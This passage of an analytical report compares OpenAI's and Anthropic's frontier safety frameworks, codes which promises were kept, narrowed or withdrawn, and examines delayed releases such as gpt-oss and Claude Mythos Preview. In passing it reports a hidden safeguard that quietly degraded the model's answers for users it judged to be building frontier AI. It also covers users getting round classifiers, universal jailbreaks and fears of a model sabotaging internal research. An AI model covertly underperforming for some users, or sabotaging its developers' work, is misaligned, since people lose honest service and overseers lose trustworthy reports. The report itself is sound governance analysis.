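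The 2023 version would have set a clearer limit for release. OpenAI would have had to lower Astra's score two levels, from critical to medium, and have outsiders audit its results. The company's safeguards and limits on access might have lowered the score enough, but it would have had to commit to a specific score that the auditors could check.

### The Preparedness team and the unfinished rewrite

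The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, weeks before the Astra warning. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report was right, disbanding the team would not have broken the framework's rules then in force. The 2023 version had given the team specific duties, but the 2025 version's decision-making rules no longer mentioned it by name.

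On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November, the company described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but such a description is easier to change than a rule. OpenAI had therefore trained and released a Critical model under a framework it had called insufficient.

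### Outcome

Before releasing o3, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing its 2023 limits on persuasion and self-copying, and its rule against releasing models above "medium" risk. It narrowed or reinterpreted its promises of independent audits and of tests throughout training. If the Financial Times was right about fine-tuning, OpenAI had already broken its promise to test fine-tuned copies of its models when it changed the framework's text.

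There is not enough public evidence to check whether OpenAI followed its rules for GPT-5.3-Codex or to verify its claim that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

OpenAI **narrowed or reinterpreted** its promise to halt development at the Critical level. It stopped only part of the work and decided for itself when its new safeguards were good enough. A defender could code the promise as kept, because the text let OpenAI set the standard and the company says it did so before resuming its largest run. OpenAI also made a sacrifice by holding back its most capable model and its largest training run for weeks while rivals could continue. But the breach at the outside company had already forced OpenAI to improve its security, so it is unclear how much OpenAI would have given up for the framework alone.

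## Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic released the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), three months before OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing more capable models if its safeguards did not keep up with them. The promise lasted through three revisions, but Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

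### How the 2023 policy worked

The first RSP, dated 19 September 2023, linked capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. ASL-2 applied to the models available at the time. ASL-3 applied to models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and it required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. It had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

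Anthropic was to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This applied almost regardless of what rivals did, even if one had a better chatbot. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, quotes the one exception. In an "extreme emergency", Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it.

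Suppose a model with ASL-2 safeguards was getting better at biology. Anthropic had to test it each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to ensure that a model that passed would need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, so the next test, due at four times, would come first. Once a test suggested the model was close to the threshold, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 safeguards. It could not release the model until its filters could reliably block questions about weapons. If its security was too weak to protect the weights from theft, it also had to stop training the model until the security was ready.

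Anthropic hoped that its promise to pause would force its own staff to build safeguards sooner, and that other companies would copy the policy. It also recognised that some later safeguards, such as those against state-backed attackers, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It hoped that by the time these were needed, the danger would be obvious and governments would help. The 2023 policy included no good plan for what to do if governments did not help. Read literally, it required Anthropic to pause for as long as the safeguards were out of reach.

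### Version 2.0: a wider exception

Anthropic widened the exception for rivals on 15 October 2024. In a footnote to version 2.0, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" measures. If it did so, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. A capable rival with weaker safeguards was now enough to trigger the exception, which had previously required a reckless bad actor and an imminent catastrophe. Williams and Freund call the footnote an "escape clause" and conclude that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework six months later.

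Version 2.0 also gave Anthropic more freedom in testing. It extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold buffer. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, which would have triggered ASL-3 under the first version, now led only to more tests and faster preparation. One change was arguably stricter, because Anthropic could no longer clear a model just by running a preset list of tests and had to make a positive case that the model was far enough from each threshold.

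On its RSP updates page, Anthropic (2026) also admitted four lapses in the policy's first year. Its latest tests were three days late. It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and Anthropic did not design the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of these lapses added more than minimal risk.

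The missing buffer matters more than the three-day testing delay, which hardly matters, because the testing schedule depended on the buffer. Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not confidently predict such a margin, so in 2023 it had made a promise that it did not know how to keep. The company deserves credit for publishing lapses that outsiders would probably never have found, but it responded to the late tests and the missing buffer by relaxing the rules.

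### May 2025: a narrower standard and new safeguards

Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. It also split the AI research threshold into AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher AI R&D-5, the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This may well be a better way to plan, but Anthropic withdrew the promise just as it was falling due, seven weeks before releasing its first ASL-3 model.

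Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch of that model, Claude Opus 4. It amended a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's control. The new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders separately. Anthropic therefore no longer had to protect the weights from a skilled employee acting alone, or from an employee of ordinary skill whom a foreign government had bribed or threatened.

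Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It said the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any question, than through theft. It also said few employees would be able to steal a model. In AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which could happen without theft.

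This reasoning is plausible, although a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic could have made the same arguments in March, when it revised the policy without making this change. The most likely explanation, which Anthropic did not give, is that it checked its security before the launch and either found that it did not meet the old wording or could not be sure that it did.

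Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model crossed the bioweapons threshold, but it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI models that look for dangerous content. Some read the user's prompt, while others read the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic's October 2024 plans also included having a lightweight model scan conversations afterwards and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model, and having staff respond quickly to new jailbreaks. Vetted users with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions. To prevent theft of the model's weights, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that copying such large files would take a long time.

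Anthropic later wrote that it had managed this "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", without giving a figure. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on carrying out the policy and later led its third version, described work that is hard to put a price on. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and with partner companies that offered the models on their own platforms and had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the RSP, though he was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort. He has an interest in the company's reputation, as an employee and as the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, but his doubt about the value of the work makes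 his account of the effort involved more believable.

Within eight days, Anthropic relaxed one part of its ASL-3 standard and accepted a real burden to meet the rest. If it had cared only about the launch, it could have used the ambiguous test results to declare Opus 4 safe enough for ASL-2. But a company that treated its published standard as fixed would have improved its defences against insiders or postponed the launch. Anthropic's conduct is consistent with taking the policy seriously while also being prepared to edit it to meet a release date.

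### Version 3.0: the pause disappears

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
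| Safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Pause development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by states | Required at later thresholds | Recommendation to the industry |
| AI research threshold | Automating an entry-level researcher, then a dramatic acceleration of progress | Two years of AI progress in one |
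| Written case that AI research risks are acceptable | Required at the entry-level threshold | Recommendation to the industry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards for later levels | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Reports on risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports on all public models every three to six months |

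Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay for it.

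These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one leading competitor is careless. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for the rewrite, and it is where competitive pressure is greatest. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals had weaker ones, but now begins with weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

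Anthropic changed the AI research threshold at a convenient time. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it had determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach AI R&D-4, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The new threshold was roughly the old AI R&D-5, so Anthropic kept the more distant threshold and removed the one it was about to reach. Even though it had determined that Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

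Risk Reports are a real addition because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and Anthropic must explain in them why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If the explanation relies heavily on arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate body that helps oversee the company. But version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed information readers would need to judge the report's conclusions. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

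### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had expected it to be clear when a model crossed one of its thresholds. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not call the risk low, and passing such tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company will struggle to persuade governments or rivals to act if it cannot say with confidence that its model is dangerous.

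Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. California, New York and the European Union had passed new laws, but American federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible without government help. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

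The central argument is that a pause by one developer removes only part of the danger to the public, because that danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, it loses its lead, its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models, and the least careful companies set the pace of development. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

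Karnofsky added that Anthropic's old policy gave everyone involved an incentive to convince themselves that a model had not crossed a later threshold. Declaring that it had would have required safeguards that he saw no realistic way to build in time, except by pausing, possibly for years. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, and argued that burdensome rules with small benefits could turn a company against safety work in general.

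### How good is the collective-action argument?

The argument is sound but incomplete. If several companies are a few months apart, one company's pause delays the arrival of dangerous models by a few months at most. But every company in the race can make the same argument, and Google and OpenAI had already made some of their safeguards depend on their rivals' conduct. If each developer continues because the others would, none of them stops, even if all of them would prefer to. A company's reputation for care also depends on what it does, so if it takes the same risks as a reckless rival to keep up, it has less claim to be the more careful of the two.

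Anthropic's conclusion also depends on what a pause would have achieved. Williams and Freund thought a pause could have credibly signalled that the risks were serious and prompted others to act on the shared problem. A Risk Report that discloses a high risk while defending the release will not get the same reaction. Williams and Freund also argued that a company that believes in the collective-action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic then was. Anthropic did more that November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed federal legislation that would include limits on the speed of AI development.

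GovAI's two researchers became more positive than they had been at first. They saw three choices for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last because they thought it was better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

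Anthropic could also have promised a shorter pause, of weeks or a few months, which would have been easier to sustain than an open-ended one and still have allowed time for safeguards. Nine months later, it turned out to be able to sustain such a pause.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise that people had based their careers on. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and that he should hold it to account. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He said he had always expected fundamental changes, as in any new kind of project, and that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

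Nobody can check the private conversations, but Anthropic's own documents support the critics. The changelog for version 2.0 refers to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the previous policy had committed it to keep risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description overlooks the escape clause, but since Anthropic itself described the old promise as unconditional, outsiders understandably read it the same way.

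Another objection is that a company cannot commit itself through a document it can rewrite. Under version 3.0, the board can change the RSP after consulting the LTBT, without any outsider's agreement, and Anthropic has to publish the new text only by the day it takes effect. If the leadership can remove a duty on the day it would apply, Anthropic will pause only if its leaders want to, and they could do that without a policy.

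Laws affect what people do even though parliaments can repeal them. Similarly, a promise that its author can rewrite has some force if rewriting it damages the author's reputation, and Anthropic drew public criticism and lost trust when it rewrote its promise. That prospect was apparently enough to make it build the ASL-3 safeguards, but not enough to secure a pause that might have lasted for years. In practice, the RSP committed Anthropic either to follow its rules or to announce that it was changing them, which means something but is much less than many readers believed they had been promised.

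### The dispute over advancing the frontier

The loss of the pause especially disappointed people who believed that Anthropic had already abandoned an earlier promise. Some early supporters had understood from its leaders that it would stay close to the frontier of AI without pushing it forward, and its decision to hold back a chatbot in 2022 was consistent with that. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and said the largest version outperformed its rivals, including GPT-4, on most common tests. Employees disputed that the company had ever promised not to do this. A critic reported that they had assured him the RSP was an explicit commitment, unlike any vague earlier statements.

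The evidence for the alleged promise is people's memories of private conversations. The RSP did not forbid Anthropic from releasing the best model in the world with the required safeguards. But the supporters' worry was reasonable, and Dario Amodei has since acknowledged it, writing in his November essay that a leading company has more power to get others to adopt good practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He argued that Anthropic's record justified the strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that this is a bad tradeoff if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

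### Later revisions and the threshold of November 2026

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2 April 2026) clarified the AI research threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which may take more than doubling each researcher's output. For example, if developers normally triple both their compute and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain, doubling the rate would mean a gain of roughly 81 times in one year.

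In the same version, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. This changed little, because a company can consider a pause and decide against it. Version 3.2, on 29 April, made a more substantial change by giving the LTBT the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updates between reports.

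Anthropic has also met some of the roadmap's goals. It promised to develop, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but the comparison with outsiders' findings provided a definite standard.

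On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its stock-market filing that it had met the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the finding was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The finding is compatible with Anthropic's statement a day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that this particular model probably did not meet the threshold. The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR, which read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures.

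The new finding is the closest available test of what the rewrite changed. The old policy required security against state attackers for a model that could double the pace of progress, and required Anthropic to pause if it could not provide that security. The new policy does not require a pause, but the company must pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, examine its models for misaligned behaviour, and publish its findings for outside review. The comparison is imperfect because the old rule applied to individual models and the new finding concerns expected ones. The situation that Karnofsky had expected within two years arrived in less than nine months, at least by Anthropic's forecast.

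The finding also gives some support to his argument about incentives. Anthropic declared the threshold met before any single model had clearly met it. It would have had a strong reason not to do this when the penalty was a pause, but the announcement was easier to make once it had fewer consequences.

Twenty days later, Amodei announced the six-week training delay. He said no security incident had prompted it, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if its safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to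 improve later ones.

The RSP's surviving promises to delay do not seem to have required this delay, since Anthropic had neither a clear lead nor rivals who had all shown strong safeguards. It is therefore evidence that the company will give up some time without a rule requiring it, though the old promise could have required a much larger sacrifice. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is also an if-then commitment, but outsiders cannot test its condition, which is a belief held by the company's leaders.

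### Outcome

| Promise | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards fall behind | **Openly withdrawn** | Version 3.0, before any known case that required a pause |
| Apply ASL-3 protections against misuse near the bioweapons threshold | **Kept** | In place when Claude Opus 4 launched |
| Meet the original ASL-3 security standard | **Narrowed or reinterpreted** | Version 2.2 excluded more insiders eight days before the launch |
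| Define each level's tests in advance | **Openly withdrawn** | Version 2.1 |
| Run full tests at least every three months | **Kept late** | Three days late in 2024 |
| Design tests with a sixfold buffer | **Broken** | Anthropic's admission about one domain |
| Make a written case at the entry-level AI research threshold | **Openly withdrawn** | Version 3.0, two weeks after Anthropic found the threshold hard to rule out |
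| Improve internal searches for jailbreaks by January 2027 | **Kept** | Completed in October 2026 |

Two of these codes are debatable. Critics would call the pause promise broken because they understood it as one Anthropic could not take back. But the policy always allowed revisions, and Anthropic announced and explained this one before any known violation of the old text. The promise to define tests in advance may have been due before Anthropic withdrew it, since Claude Opus 4 was almost certainly in development by March 2025.

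Version 3.0 also **narrowed or reinterpreted** Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The alleged promise not to advance the frontier has no public text, so it does not count as a safety commitment and is not coded here.

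## Cases in which developers delayed or withheld a model

A list of failures alone cannot show how often companies keep their promises, and restraint is harder to see than a breach. Journalists notice when a company launches a model without a safety report, but few people hear about a release that was delayed by a month. Suppose that companies kept their promises in ten hard cases and broke them in ten others, and that outsiders learned of all ten broken promises but only two of the kept ones. The public record would show broken promises in ten of twelve cases, or 83%, when the true rate was 50%.

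Anthropic delayed the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days after a controlled trial in February 2025 suggested that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which draws on a TIME investigation, describes five of the company's testers reviewing the results for hours and still not being sure the model was safe. If the results had clearly shown this danger, the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force would have required Anthropic to apply its ASL-3 safeguards, which it first used three months later.

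Three other cases are better known. In two of them, no published rule seems to have required the company to wait.

### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot, 2022–2023

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic was about a year old and had roughly 50 employees. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, dates the decision to that summer. Amodei knew that a release could bring fame and fortune, but he wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later.

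Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT's release. It had first tested the model privately for a few months with companies such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023).

No public commitment required the delay. Amodei made his decision a year before the first RSP, and in March 2023 Anthropic wrote only that it planned to make checkable commitments "in the near future". The disputed private assurances about not advancing the frontier do not count as a public commitment because they have no public text.

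At a CFR event in early 2025, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed Claude by roughly six months. Only about half of that can count as restraint to avoid starting a race. Anthropic could no longer start one after ChatGPT came out, so the last fifteen weeks need a different explanation, such as testing or preparing to serve customers. In February 2026, NDTV reported Amodei as saying that "probably the world gained a few months". By Perrigo's dates, the gain was about three months. It would be smaller if OpenAI staff heard about Claude and built ChatGPT partly in response, as some people in the field have speculated.

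The delay benefited OpenAI. Amodei said that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI", and Perrigo thought the decision had likely cost the company billions of dollars.

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET study, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner interpreted the delay of Claude as a costly signal, meaning a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a loss if it backs down. The sender can tie its hands with a public promise, sink costs at the start, accept costs that fall due later ("installment costs"), or incur upfront costs that it may recoup over time. The researchers classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not win back. They argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

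Forgone revenue is good evidence of a company's intentions, but the case fits the study's own definition poorly because Anthropic had promised nothing in public and would have faced no penalty for backing down and releasing Claude. Forgone revenue also reveals intentions only to the extent that the company expected to lose it. No chatbot had yet succeeded on ChatGPT's scale, so Amodei probably thought he was giving up much less than billions.

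Competitors must also know about a delay for it to work as a signal. Anthropic published its account of the delay on 8 March 2023, six days before it released Claude. Amodei later compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. If OpenAI did not know in 2022 that Anthropic was holding back, it could not have held back in return.

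Toner was on OpenAI's board when the study came out, and it compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. According to The New York Times, Altman reprimanded her and wrote to colleagues that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, which was then under federal investigation. His reaction suggests that a reputation for caution has commercial value, so competition can sometimes also push companies toward safety.

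### OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025

On 31 March 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model, its first since GPT-2 in 2019, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, and the developer cannot take it back.

OpenAI postponed the launch of its open-weight model twice in 2025. In June it cited a research advance that Altman called "unexpected and quite amazing" but never explained, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he said that the company needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," in a post quoted in The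 Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The second delay lasted about three weeks. OpenAI released the model on 5 August in two sizes, under the name gpt-oss (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

An earlier commitment did apply in this case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests on fine-tuned copies of a model whose weights would be released, but it set no minimum time for the tests and so did not require a delay of any particular length.

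*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers deliberately made gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden data. Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below High in both areas. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, had not reached High (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI, 2025).

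These tests addressed the Financial Times' complaint about fine-tuning for this model. The researchers used the best training methods OpenAI had in 2025, but people will still have the weights when better methods exist, a limit that more time would not have removed.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the danger. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, the small increases in danger add up.

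The delay did OpenAI little harm because the model was free to download and the wait was only three weeks, although Chinese companies were already ahead in open models. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* noted that one of them, Moonshot AI, introduced Kimi K2 in the same week as Altman's announcement. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, took the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with the Chinese companies.

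OpenAI kept its promise to test fine-tuned copies where users' access warranted it. It is unclear how much of that testing it did during the three extra weeks.

### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card on 7 April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". The concern was that the model could be used for hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work, so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers had a similar model.

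The RSP does not appear to have required Anthropic to hold back its strongest model, since the policy's thresholds concerned chemical and biological weapons and AI research, not hacking. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had also dropped its general promise to pause, which gave it more freedom to release the model.

Wider access came nine weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Mentat's *The invisible downgrade*. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* treats Fable and Mythos as a single new generation of model. The public version had safeguards that involved a less capable model and were meant to reduce the chance that someone would use Fable for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, according to a news story on Celebs Over 50, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

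This delay ended without a rival having publicly caught up. Stratechery found that Fable made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 feel "small and dumb", so Anthropic seems to have kept its lead throughout. It gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model and has not put a figure on that. Rivals did gain some information, because Anthropic announced what it had built, whereas it had kept quiet about Claude in 2022. Keeping a model from customers does little to slow a race if competitors know that it exists, and Brin's call for Google DeepMind to move faster came after the preview.

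### Explanations other than safety

A company can have several reasons to delay a model and mention only the most flattering one. The table includes an assessment of each of the most likely alternative reasons.

| Explanation | Claude, 2022 | Open-weight model, July 2025 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce computing power | Possible, mainly after ChatGPT | Unlikely, because users can run the model themselves | Possible |
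| Commercial staging | Unlikely before ChatGPT | Possible | Likely to have played some part |
| Legal exposure | Possible, but no direct evidence | Possible, but no direct evidence | Possible, but no direct evidence |
| Publicity | Very unlikely, because Anthropic kept quiet | Unlikely | Likely to have played some part |
| Quality problems | Possible in part | Possible | Very unlikely |

A shortage of computing power is the best alternative explanation for the 2022 delay. When Claude launched, a spokesperson said that Anthropic had been investing in infrastructure for serving models "for several months" and was confident it could meet demand, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic launches Claude, a chatbot to rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*. A company of 50 people might well have struggled to serve a mass audience in the summer of 2022. But it could have offered Claude to a few thousand users, so the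 shortage does not explain why it offered the public nothing.

Nearly all the evidence for the official explanation comes from Amodei, whose accounts in 2024, 2025 and 2026 agree but are not independent. One exception is a person who talked with him in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and later recalled coming away with the impression that Anthropic would wait for someone else to release a stronger model before catching up. If that memory is accurate, Anthropic did not invent its reason after losing the market. Amodei also told the CFR audience that the company had been unsure of Claude's "safety properties", which is partly a worry about quality, since safety and quality are hard to separate in a chatbot that might give dangerous answers.

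OpenAI's explanation for delaying its open-weight model in June was unrelated to safety, and it may have had further technical work to do in July. The published tests make the safety explanation for the July delay more credible, but they don't rule out technical work as a reason.

Critics had the strongest grounds for objection in the Mythos case. Molyneux suggested in *Highlights from the Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that Anthropic was using scarcity to build demand until it had enough computing power for a full release. TPI Media Group noted in April that awe at the technology was good for business and for a rumoured stock-market listing. Anthropic did file for a listing later that year. When Fable came out, Marcus complained in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company had "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model to anyone who could pay. He compared the episode to OpenAI's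 warnings about GPT-2 in 2019.

Developers also had a commercial reason to limit access. Stratechery pointed out that once a leading model is on sale, other developers, mostly Chinese, train cheap open models on its outputs. Anthropic clearly cared about what competitors did with its models. It launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that lowered the quality of the model's answers when it detected someone building frontier AI. The safeguard had little to do with hacking and would have hampered rivals. Mentat reported that Anthropic apologised and reversed this within two days.

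The danger was most likely real. Amodei said that some of the first companies to try a model, apparently Mythos, called it a "super weapon" and asked Anthropic not to release it, according to CEO Interviews. Their request is weak evidence by itself, because they had an interest in keeping the model from others. But Anthropic also gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute, which could have exposed an exaggeration within days. And Stratechery, which explains much of Anthropic's conduct by economics, accepted that the cautious release was justified. The restriction probably also suited Anthropic commercially, so it is poor evidence of what the company would do if safety and commercial interest conflicted.

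### What the delays bought

Anthropic's decision to hold back a model in 2022 delayed the race by perhaps three months, until a rival started it. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety saw the decision as a sign that the company put safety above money. Amodei thought the decision was probably right, but "not totally clear-cut".

The three-week delay at least gave OpenAI the chance to complete its checks on gpt-oss before a release it could not undo. The tests did not make the model safer, since anyone can retrain it, but they gave OpenAI a documented reason to think that the most dangerous version an attacker could make in 2025 would fall short of the company's High threshold.

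The Mythos restriction gave selected defenders nine weeks with a model that the public could not use, and it gave Anthropic time to build safeguards for the general release. The safeguards were less successful, because users apparently got around them shortly after Fable came out, according to Stratechery. The defenders' head start is more valuable, because any flaw they fixed in those weeks stays fixed even if someone later gets around the model's safeguards. Its value depends on how many flaws they fixed, and organisations outside the programme did not benefit from the early access.

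## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 and its strongest model in 2026, although no published rule seems to have required it to. It withheld the 2026 model only six weeks after dropping its promise to pause. A developer can do more or less than it promised, so it helps to compare the promises by what developers had to give up to keep them, who could check them and who could change them.

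In the table, a low cost means staff time or a few days' delay. A medium cost means weeks of delay or a lasting expense, and a high cost means months of delay, a large share of the company's compute or the loss of its technical lead. The ratings are rough estimates.

| Developer | Promise | Kind | Cost when due | Could outsiders check it? | Could the company rewrite it alone? | Outcome |
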